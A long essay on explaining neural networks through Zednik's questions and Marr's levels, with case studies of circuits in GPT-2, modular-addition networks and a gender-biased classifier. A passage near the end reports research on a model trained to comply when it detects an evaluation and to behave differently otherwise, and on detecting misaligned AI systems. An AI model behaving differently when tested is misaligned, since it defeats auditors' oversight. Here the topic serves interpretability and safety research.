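Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree with Zednik that no single explanation suits everyone. But they criticize the field-wide strategy of developing many methods and matching each to a particular context, which they call "divide and conquer". They credit it with some successes. LIME, which approximates a system with a weighted sum, has helped people judge which of several competing classifiers is better, and other methods tell applicants which changes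 to their data would have led to a different decision. However, they argue that no collection of such results explains how a system works as a whole, and that without such an explanation nobody can anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Safety depends on what the system does in those situations, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the point with CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. A heatmap could highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Inside the model, the researchers found neurons that respond to both images and text,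 which made the mistake easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict. An airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness would be dangerous.

A medical example from Boge and Mosig supports the same conclusion. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were effective against scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery in the 1930s that vitamin C prevents scurvy explained essentially all the failures and led to a cheap synthetic supply. Lind's good result with lemons had been a poor guide to how well boiled juice or limes would work.

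This is a strong argument for studying how systems work, but it weakens the matching of roles to explanations less than Kästner and Crook suggest. Airline passengers need a scanner that detects weapons, but they don't need to know how it does so as long as someone competent has found out. Developers and safety auditors can investigate this on everyone else's behalf, which is still a division of labour by role. A developer could also ask Zednik's how-question about the whole system, since it isn't limited to single outputs.

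It is less clear how much of the system anyone has to understand. In the CLIP case, a discovery about one kind of neuron explained one kind of mistake without a map of the entire model. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the research they want may take considerably more time and labour than the alternative. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt that detailed understanding will deliver the hoped-for control. It also points out that as systems become more complex, scientists tend to study collective behaviour and statistical patterns instead of reducing everything to simple mechanisms.

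Knoks and Raleigh suggest a way to decide when it is worth looking inside an opaque network. They think a reliable record is sometimes enough to justify trust. If the network is only given standardised scans of one organ, new scans will probably resemble the old ones. When the inputs vary more, a good record is weaker evidence, and there is more reason to look inside.

### What is a general-purpose model supposed to match?

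For the loan system, the relation between people's circumstances and their repayments is the obvious candidate for *f′*, the regularity that answers a why-question. But a general-purpose language model drafts letters, answers medical questions and fixes code, and it is hard to name one regularity that all these outputs should match. *Three levels for large language model cognition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Marr's levels to these models, lists several commonly discussed goals at the top level.

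Training doesn't settle what *f′* is. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, so *f′* might be a pattern in what people write. They then usually train it further to give answers that get high ratings, so *f′* might instead be a pattern in what raters like, whereas most users would prefer accurate answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether humans use only ten percent of their brains, and it replies that this is a myth. The reply is true, raters would probably approve of it, and many texts make the same point, so the model could be tracking any of these properties. As with the tanks and the weather, we can tell which one it tracks only from cases where a reply has some of these properties but not others. But a language model has far more properties it could track, and it may track different ones on different subjects.

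This is much easier when the task is fixed, as in a case Boge and Mosig describe. Particle physicists had a network that separated signals from background data, and suspected it had learned certain physical quantities that no one had supplied. Adding those quantities to the training data hardly improved the network, but its performance collapsed when researchers statistically removed the information from the data. This was good evidence that the network had been using that information, although it didn't show how. Boge and Mosig distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining what in the world makes its predictions succeed. The physicists could investigate the second because they had one well-defined task and could use theory to choose which quantities to try.

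Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that there is no mystery about neural networks, because people designed and built them and so know their mechanistic structure and what they are for. But people can know what a system is for without knowing what it tracks, as with the network in Zednik's story, which everybody knew was for recognising tanks. The structure that people design also differs from the structure that a network learns. Kästner and Crook note that programmers choose features like the number of layers and the learning algorithm, whereas the organisation they want explained emerges in training.

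A better response is to ask why-questions about a particular use of a model. If a bank uses a language model to rate lending risk from applicants' letters, the bank has given the model a task, and an auditor can compare the ratings with later repayments. This fits Zednik's definition, because *f′* may be a regularity in the environment where people use the system. Circuit researchers narrow the question similarly when they choose one behaviour to study. In the year study of GPT-2 small, for example, the relevant regularity was that wars end after they begin.

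This response has a drawback. The original loan system learned from borrowers' records, so it was trained in an environment similar to the one it works in, but the language model learned mostly from text that had nothing to do with the bank's customers. Its ratings might match repayments in the auditor's sample only because people with steady incomes happened to write more polished letters, and the match could disappear once applicants started using chatbots to write their letters. The model's developer is in a worse position than the bank, because it may not know what its customers will use the model for, in which case it can't answer their why-questions in advance.

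### What is left of the matching

Claims about which explanation a role needs are strongest when they follow from a specific task. A teller can't enter a date of birth without knowing the format, and an engineer can't change an intermediate variable without finding it. The applicants discussed earlier also clearly need to know which of their data the lender used, though calling this a why-question adds little. For auditors, the safety argument favours the passage in which Zednik says examiners ask how as well as why, at least when they have to judge a system that will meet unfamiliar inputs.

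The back-office employee and the applicant both need at least an answer to the why-question. The employee may have to justify the decision as well as interpret the score, and the applicant may want that justification more than the regularity behind the score. Whoever explains the decision also has to find out whether the applicant hopes to reapply or to contest it, which they can't tell from her role. If the lender uses a general-purpose model, someone must specify what the model is supposed to do for the lender before anyone can answer a why-question about it.

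## Which of the four questions does a circuit answer?

Once researchers have settled on one narrow task for a model, they can check which of Zednik's four questions their circuit answers. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is a good one to check, because they reported its gaps as well as its successes.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The task is to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, and scored the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because "Mary" only needs a higher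 logit than "John". The correct name's probability averaged 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model answers correctly 79.7% of the time.

A simple procedure would solve the task: find all the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

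| Class | Heads | Position they mainly draw on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | First "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The preceding word | Mark the word after the first "John" as following that name |
| Induction heads | 4 | The word after the first "John" | Signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
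| Name movers | 3 | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Replace the name movers when researchers switch those off |

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output and found the name movers first. To test whether these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it drew on only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

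But a head that copies names could just as well copy "John", so something has to direct it to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads do this (the S stands for "subject"). They could be passing on the name to avoid, "John", or the position to avoid, the place where "John" first occurs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for instance, reverses the information about position but leaves "John" as the name to avoid. The results roughly fit a simple formula:

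*score ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name*

Each signal counts as 1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it points to the wrong person, and the name signal counts as 0 if it is an unrelated name. With the position reversed and the name intact, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured score was −0.99, which means GPT-2 small now rated "John" as the more likely of the two names, so position matters more than the name. Putting extra text in front of the sentence hardly changed the score, which suggests that the position signal depends on the distance between the two Johns rather than their place in the whole text.

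The circuit's faithfulness of 87% means that it scored 3.10 on its own, 0.46 less than the full model. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses. They switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and compared the two scores, which should stay close if the circuit is complete. The scores did stay close when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two scores, nearly as large as the full model's original score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

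Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in a similar way. Switching off all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the circuit with all 26 heads, scoring within 0.1 of the full model.

The circuit also leaves the MLPs unexplained. Wang and colleagues kept all of them running throughout the main experiments. In a separate check, switching off any single MLP except the one in the first layer did little harm, but switching off all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on components whose contribution nobody had worked out.

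### One circuit, four questions

Wang and colleagues had most of their answer to the what-question before they looked for the heads responsible. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm would solve it, and they had already measured GPT-2 small's success at it. Their answer covers only sentences from 15 templates and a comparison between two names.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues find new cases where GPT-2 small fails. Because the heads detect repetition, a second "Mary" should cause errors, so the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these failures by trial and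 error.

The circuit mainly answers the how-question. Zednik asks for the intermediate states and the transitions between them, and the circuit supplies several: a repeated name, the position of its first occurrence, and reduced attention to that position. The evidence is stronger than a diagnostic classifier's because changing these states also changed the output. The heads only partly fit Zednik's description of a feature detector. They are sensitive to the relevant feature and affect the output, but they are not unique, since two kinds of head signal the repetition and eight other heads can take over from the name movers. A developer who switched off the name movers would therefore not stop GPT-2 small from copying names.

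The study offers much less on the why-question. The behaviour might reflect that people seldom give things to themselves, or that a name that has occurred only once is more likely to come next than one that has just been repeated. These two regularities coincide in the original templates, as friendly tanks and sunshine did in the photographs. They lead to different predictions when Mary's name occurs twice, because she is still the likely recipient but her name no longer occurs only once. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of those sentences, so counting repetitions cannot fully explain the behaviour. Experiments on attention heads cannot establish whether either regularity holds in English.

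Wang and colleagues address "why" in an everyday sense. They suggest that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. They also speculate that the negative heads limit the model's penalty for confident mistakes during training. Both are guesses about how training produced the circuit, a question that doesn't fit neatly into any of Zednik's four.

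A circuit does not answer Zednik's where-question, which is about the physical components that carry out a computation. It gives locations only within the network. One of the name movers, for example, is head 9.9, meaning head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. If someone copies GPT-2 small from a laptop to a data centre, that head keeps the same label but runs on different physical components. Knowing that a step happens in head 9.9 would not help an investigator recover data from a damaged car, or help a regulator find out which country an applicant's data are in.

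The two senses of "where" are easy to confuse because they usually go together in a brain. A neuron is both a node in a network and a piece of tissue, so a neuroscientist who traces a step to certain neurons has located it in both senses. In an artificial network, the two coincide only on specialised chips that give each unit its own hardware. Zednik allows one finding to answer both how and where in that case. But Zednik is not entirely strict about the distinction, writing that diagnostic classifiers can address where-questions only by indicating that a representation is somewhere in the system as a whole. That sounds more like a place in the network than a place on a chip. It is clearer to call head 9.9 a network location and keep "where" for hardware.

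### Algorithm or implementation?

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about which level circuits belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits and activation patching at the implementational level. They put methods from cognitive psychology, which infer a system's representations from its behaviour, at the algorithmic level. In one of their examples, researchers asked GPT-4 to pair words with the names "Julia" and "Ben". It often paired "Julia" with home and wedding, and "Ben" with office and salary, but when they asked it directly whether women were poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. The researchers thus found evidence of associations that the model's direct answers did not reveal, without examining its internals.

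Ku and colleagues in effect sort research by method, treating it as algorithmic if cognitive psychologists would do it and implementational if neuroscientists would. This is convenient for borrowing techniques, but an experiment on a network's parts can also reveal the procedure the network follows. Swapping names in the S-inhibition experiment showed which information the model uses to avoid "John", which is a fact about its representations. Ku and colleagues also write that interventions have revealed algorithms with several parts, and that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) takes a middle position, placing the main strength of circuit-style research at the implementational level but treating the algorithmic level as where it overlaps with prompting, the study of models through their responses to text.

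Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, instead describe circuit discovery as "algorithmic interpretation". They argue that without such an interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. We could say only that its activations are the representations and that running it from start to finish is the algorithm.

They also raise a difficulty for the idea that circuits answer how-questions. As far as they knew in 2024, every circuit researchers had found in a real language model had required a full description of the algorithm in advance. If so, a circuit study tests and locates a how-answer that somebody already had. This is partly true of the indirect-object study, which began with a task that a three-step procedure would solve. But the procedure did not include position signals or backup heads, which the researchers discovered through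 their experiments.

Another reason to resist the label "implementation" is that, in one sense of the word, people already know everything about a network's implementation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the implementational level to be the multiplications that the weights specify and the way hardware performs them. A trace of the whole computation for a given input is then a trivial explanation at this level, and every network has one. For the sentence about Mary and John, the trace would list every number GPT-2 small computes on the way to its answer. It would be correct in every detail, and would even amount to a proof that this input gives this output, but it would not help anyone see how the model avoids "John".

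Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead want an explanation whose steps match the network's own. They treat this match as a property at the algorithmic level and distinguish it from the usual measure of faithfulness, which compares only outputs. By their standard, the 87% score is not evidence that Wang and colleagues described the steps correctly. That evidence has to come from the separate experiments on copying and on the two signals.

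Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show why "algorithm" is ambiguous too. The transformer's software specifies one algorithm, a fixed series of matrix multiplications. Engineers understand this algorithm well, as they do the chips that run it, but they don't know the procedure that emerged in training. The matrix multiplications are the same for any task a given model performs, whereas the learned procedure for one task might be "find the repeated name and avoid it".

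*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses two of Zednik's words, "what" and "where", with different meanings. In the paper, "what" is the algorithm that explains a behaviour, and "where" is the part of the network that carries it out. Some studies work "where-then-what", finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. Others work "what-then-where", starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for activations that match its steps. In Zednik's terms, both are ways to answer a how-question.

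| Source | The learned algorithm | The heads or neurons that carry it out | The hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zednik | "How" | Part of "how", unless the units have their own hardware | "Where" |
| Méloux and colleagues | "What" | "Where" | No term |
| Ku and colleagues | Algorithmic level | Implementational level | No separate level |
| Davies and Khakzar | Algorithmic level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
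| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Algorithmic level | Algorithmic level if they match the steps of an explanation | Implementational level |

A fourth level would remove most of this disagreement. Marr's 1976 list had four levels and separated the mechanisms an algorithm uses from the hardware underneath them. Attention heads fit well among the mechanisms. Ku and colleagues mention similar proposals by Allen Newell and John Anderson, who each suggested separating an algorithm from the cognitive architecture that runs it.

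Marr has only three levels, so it helps to split the result of a circuit study into two parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the responsible part of a network from interpreting what that part does. The list of 26 heads and their connections gives locations in the network, and an automated circuit search produces only this list. The account of repeated names and position signals is an algorithm, and only that account answers Zednik's how-question.

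A location does not determine the algorithm either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and interpretation. Many subsets of neurons computed the function perfectly, and a single subset could have several interpretations that all fitted its activations.

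Conversely, researchers can describe an algorithm without locating its parts. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. In that work, researchers grouped a network's activations into a few states and recorded which symbols moved it from one state to another. Suppose a network checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Its algorithm could be described with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 would switch between them. This description would answer the how-question without identifying any neurons.

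### Adding on a clock face

If locations and algorithms can vary separately, two networks might use different parts to run the same algorithm. The clearest test so far comes from modular addition, which is addition on a circle. For example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so (9 + 5) mod 12 = 2. Here 12 is the modulus, *n*, the number at which counting starts again. Researchers like the task because they can check a network on every possible input. With *n* = 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs.

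According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies have repeatedly found that the networks learn to begin by arranging the numbers in a circle. A network often uses several circles, each with a different frequency. On a circle of frequency 1, neighbouring numbers sit side by side, as on a clock. At frequency 5 on a 12-hour clock, each number is five places further round than the one before it.

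The disagreement was over the next step. Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles. If the two numbers sit at angles *A* and *B*, it computes the point at angle *A* + *B*, which requires multiplication:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

Researchers came to call this the "clock" circuit. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another, the "pizza", in networks whose attention treats every position equally. These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only addition. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, 87% of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction, but only halfway out. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on the clock, is on the opposite side of the centre. All three midpoints are on one straight line, and every other answer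 has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza.

The network needs a second circle of a different frequency to tell the answers apart, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the first circle, where all the lines cross.

The two circuits appeared to be rival answers to the same how-question, and Zhong and colleagues reported finding both in one network. This cast doubt on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. If tiny networks could differ so much on such a simple task, a circuit from one language model might reveal little about another.

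*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. It also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, so it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number is on both lists.

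This works exactly because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no factors to use, and the networks instead use approximate groups. On each circle, certain neurons respond when the answer lies in a particular stretch. Circles of different frequencies have different numbers as neighbours, so a wrong answer that looks right on one circle usually looks wrong on another. McCracken and colleagues model the score of a candidate answer *k* as a sum over the network's frequencies *f*:

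*score(k) = sum of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)*

The right answer gets the maximum score of 1 for each frequency. With *n* = 59 and frequencies 1 and 20, the right answer scores 2 and its immediate neighbour scores 0.99 − 0.53 = 0.46, so the second circle rules the neighbour out. But a number three away from the right answer still scores 1.94. Adding frequency 7 lowers that score to 1.33 and raises the right answer's score to 3.

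McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows very slowly, as the logarithm of *n*. By their formula, when *n* is 59, six random frequencies give at least a 95% chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than 0.6. When *n* is a hundred times larger, nine frequencies give the same chance of a lead above 0.9. The networks they trained, with one to four layers and both prime and composite values of *n*, followed the predicted pattern.

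At this stage they still accepted that clocks and pizzas could be different circuits. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. One programmer may store the points still to visit in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled programs can look quite different, but both carry out breadth-first search.

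Seven months later, an overlapping team concluded in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the circuits did not differ even in that way. They downloaded one "clock" and one "pizza" network that Zhong's team had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, and the activations formed the flat disc that midpoints produce, not the ring that adding angles would have produced. They also proved that the clock cannot arise if the neurons meet certain symmetry conditions, and found that trained networks almost always meet them. All the experiments used *n* = 59.

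This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who cited Nanda's account as an explanation that matches a network's own steps. Nanda and colleagues had supported it by switching off parts of the network. The circles and the frequencies have held up, but the step that adds the angles apparently has not. Even a careful answer to the "how" question can therefore be right about the representations and wrong about what the network does with them.

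Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a difference in some simple networks, which receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks keep the two positions separate, as the four values cos *A*, sin *A*, cos *B* and sin *B*, and their activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The other networks keep only two values, cos *A* + cos *B* and sin *A* + sin *B*, which give the disc. Adding the matching values turns the torus into the disc, but the disc can't be turned back into the torus because the sums don't show which input contributed what.

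The what-question therefore has the same answer for both kinds of network, and McCracken's strategy describes both, but they differ in representation and in the neurons they use. They can differ because, as with Marr's cash registers, each level only partly determines the one below. Different procedures may compute the same function, and circuits that share a procedure may still have different parts.

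By Marr's standard, the disc and the torus belong to different algorithms, because he counted the choice of notation as part of the algorithmic level. McCracken's "abstract algorithm" is a coarser description that ignores this difference. It is enough for someone who only wants to know how such networks distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wants to change how one of the networks treats its first input needs the finer description, because only the torus keeps that input separate.

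## Can someone who asks why do without knowing how?

Someone who asks only why a network behaves as it does may still need to know how it works. Several regularities in the environment often fit a system's record equally well, as in the story of the tanks and the weather, and studying the environment doesn't show which one the system is using. Zednik holds that such a person doesn't need to know the circuit and should look at the environment instead, since two networks can run different algorithms and still compute the same function.

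### Two loan assessors

Imagine a town with two districts, Hillside and Dockside. Every past loan applicant from Hillside was well paid, every one from Dockside was poorly paid, and the Dockside applicants defaulted more often. A lender trains two networks on these records. One ends up using only income and the other only district:

| Applicant | Score from the income assessor | Score from the district assessor |
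|---|---|---|
| Well paid, Hillside | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Poorly paid, Dockside | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Well paid, Dockside | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Poorly paid, Hillside | 0.8 | 0.3 |

All the past applicants fall in the first two rows, where the assessors agree. Someone who studies the town will discover that low earners default more often and that Dockside residents do too. Either pattern could be *f′*, the regularity that the system's function *f* tracks, and studying more records of the same kind would not reveal which.

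The difference matters to a well-paid applicant from Dockside, who gets 0.3 from the income assessor and 0.8 from the district assessor. It also matters to a poorly paid applicant from Dockside, who gets 0.8 from both, because a pay rise would lower her score from the income assessor, but only moving house would lower her score from the district assessor.

The lender can tell the assessors apart by entering an application for an invented, well-paid Dockside resident. From a single score, 0.3 or 0.8, the lender can tell which of the two regularities an assessor follows without looking inside it.

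Alternatively, an engineer can use activation patching to change the network's intermediate variables. She takes a poorly paid past applicant from Dockside, finds the activation that carries the district, and replaces it with the corresponding activation from a Hillside applicant, leaving income alone. Inside the network, this creates a combination that no past applicant had, a low income and a Hillside address. The district assessor's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3, while the income assessor's stays at 0.8. The method works only if the network stores income and district separately and the engineer can tell which is which. Since the two always varied together in the records, she would have to trace each activation back to the form field it came from.

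The invented application shows nothing about how either assessor works, and the lender doesn't need it to. The lender needs some knowledge of how the system behaves outside its past record. A complete answer to the what-question would supply this, because it would include the last two rows of the table. So whether someone can do without the "how" depends on how much of *f* they can learn from outside the system.

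### When changing the inputs is enough

Changing the inputs works well when a system has few of them, a tester can change each one separately, and the number of tries is unlimited. With 100 income bands, 20 districts and 60 possible years of birth, there are only 120,000 different applications. A computer could score them all, and studying a circuit would then reveal nothing more about which regularities the scores match. Experiments that test for discrimination by sending employers matched applications use the same idea with far fewer tries.

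This kind of test works less well when the tester can't change one feature without changing others. Suppose the lender's system reads letters instead of forms. A Dockside letter may mention the address, a local school, an employer by the harbour and a bus route. If the tester changes only the address, the other clues remain. If she changes them all, she has also changed the applicant's education and job history, and can't be sure which change moved the score. She may also never think to test the feature that matters.

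Testing can also miss rare triggers. Suppose an assessor decides by income except when an application names one particular employer, which happens once in 100,000 applications. A test on 10,000 randomly chosen applications would miss the exception about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who suspected that employer could check with two applications, but random testing gives her no reason to suspect it.

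No one can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the problem. Two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of results, even if they predict different behaviour everywhere else. The problem is worse if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, that complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. A loan system like that could score an auditor's invented applicants by income and real applicants by district. Santos-Grueiro concludes that ruling this out would require evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

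A circuit doesn't automatically provide that evidence. If none of the researchers' prompts contains the trigger, the parts that respond to it may stay inactive and never appear in the circuit. Looking inside the model is more promising for a feature like the district, which affects every score and goes unnoticed only because it always varies with something else.

Evidence from inside a model may also need support from behaviour before it convinces anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues this about AI systems that might be working against people. Malign-looking internal reasoning could be enough if researchers could read it and the malign parts also predicted what the system did.

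### How independent are Marr's levels?

Marr thought the levels constrain one another only loosely, which seems to support Zednik's advice. But philosophers disagree about what the computational level is for, and the advice makes sense only on some readings. Some think this level only describes the behaviour that needs explaining, and that all the explaining is done at the levels below. On this view, a why-answer isn't an explanation. Others treat the computational level as an incomplete sketch of the mechanism, which later research fills in. On that view, a why-answer is an unfinished how-answer.

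*Marr on computational-level theories* (Shagrir, 2010) defends the reading that Zednik adopts, in which the "why" part explains why the function a system computes is appropriate for its task. The "why" part does this by showing that relations among the system's internal states resemble relations among the things those states represent.

*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) illustrates this with eye movements. To control them, the brain converts signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position by integrating, which means adding up velocity over time. An eye that turns at 10 degrees per second for a fifth of a second ends up 2 degrees from where it started. If the neurons multiplied or factorised the signals instead, the eye would end up in the wrong place. They integrate because position is the integral of velocity,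 which is true however the neurons carry out the integration.

Researchers also discovered the function partly by looking outside the system. Recordings had shown that velocity signals went in and position signals came out, and the known relation between velocity and position suggested that the step in between was integration. So Zednik's advice has had at least one success in neuroscience. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers already knew what the signals represented and only one relation was an obvious candidate, whereas the loan example has two.

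Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was "overly optimistic" about this method because he assumed that the relevant facts about the environment would always be apparent. They often aren't, and an intuitive idea of a system's task may be wrong, in which case the explanations based on it are wrong too.

They also insist that the levels below add something of their own. For example, biologists often find two components that inhibit each other in the networks that control genes. Mathematical models show that this arrangement can act as a switch that turns on only when the input is strong and turns off only when it falls much lower. Researchers can establish this without knowing what the two components are, so the arrangement explains something that a list of parts does not. But not every set of parts can produce this arrangement, so someone still has to study the parts.

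For Bechtel and Shagrir, each level answers a question that the others don't, but findings at any level can guide research at the others. Facts about the environment limit which algorithms could work, and an algorithm that a system appears to use can lead researchers to features of the environment they had overlooked. For example, an engineer who finds that a loan assessor combines an applicant's postcode with the age of their building might check whether people in old buildings near the harbour default more often.

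"The system tracks income" is a complete why-answer, though it mentions no variable inside the network. The evidence for it may still have to come from inside the network. This is compatible with what Zednik says a why-answer contains, but not with advice to look for the answer only outside the network.

### A classifier that used gender to guess professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this in real networks in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, with a problem much like that of the two assessors. They built a training set from Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender, using only the biographies of male professors and female nurses. A classifier could get every one right by recognising either profession or gender.

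The classifiers were simple additions to two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Each took a weighted sum of the model's activations and output "professor" or "nurse". Marks and colleagues evaluated them on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that used only profession would match people's genders half the time.

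The Pythia classifier's answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about almost all the male professors and female nurses, but went by gender for about three in four of the female professors and male nurses. Its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups was 24.4%.

To find out what the classifiers were using without consulting the balanced set, the researchers looked for circuits made of features instead of whole heads or neurons. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

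*activations = (strength of feature 1 × its direction) + (strength of feature 2 × its direction) + … + a constant + error*

The error term holds whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, and kept the most important ones. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They then examined by hand the passages that activated each feature most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the task. Many of these concerned gender, such as features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

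The last step was to set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues call the procedure SHIFT. They compared it with several alternatives on the balanced set:

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
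| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Remove random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Remove features judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, then retrain | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Use only similarity to listed concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Remove neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
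| Remove features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The first three rows give the clearest evidence about the why-question. Removing random features changed almost nothing, while removing the chosen ones reduced the match with gender nearly to chance. Both classifiers had therefore mostly been tracking gender. The researchers worked this out by examining the classifiers' internal features, without using any labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor.

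The results are more mixed as a repair. Removing features made the Gemma classifier worse at recognising professions, and before retraining it did worse than the classifier that used only listed concepts. After retraining, both classifiers came close to those trained on balanced data. Neurons were a poor substitute for features because most were impossible to interpret, and those that mattered most for gender also helped recognise professions.

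### Was it necessary to look inside?

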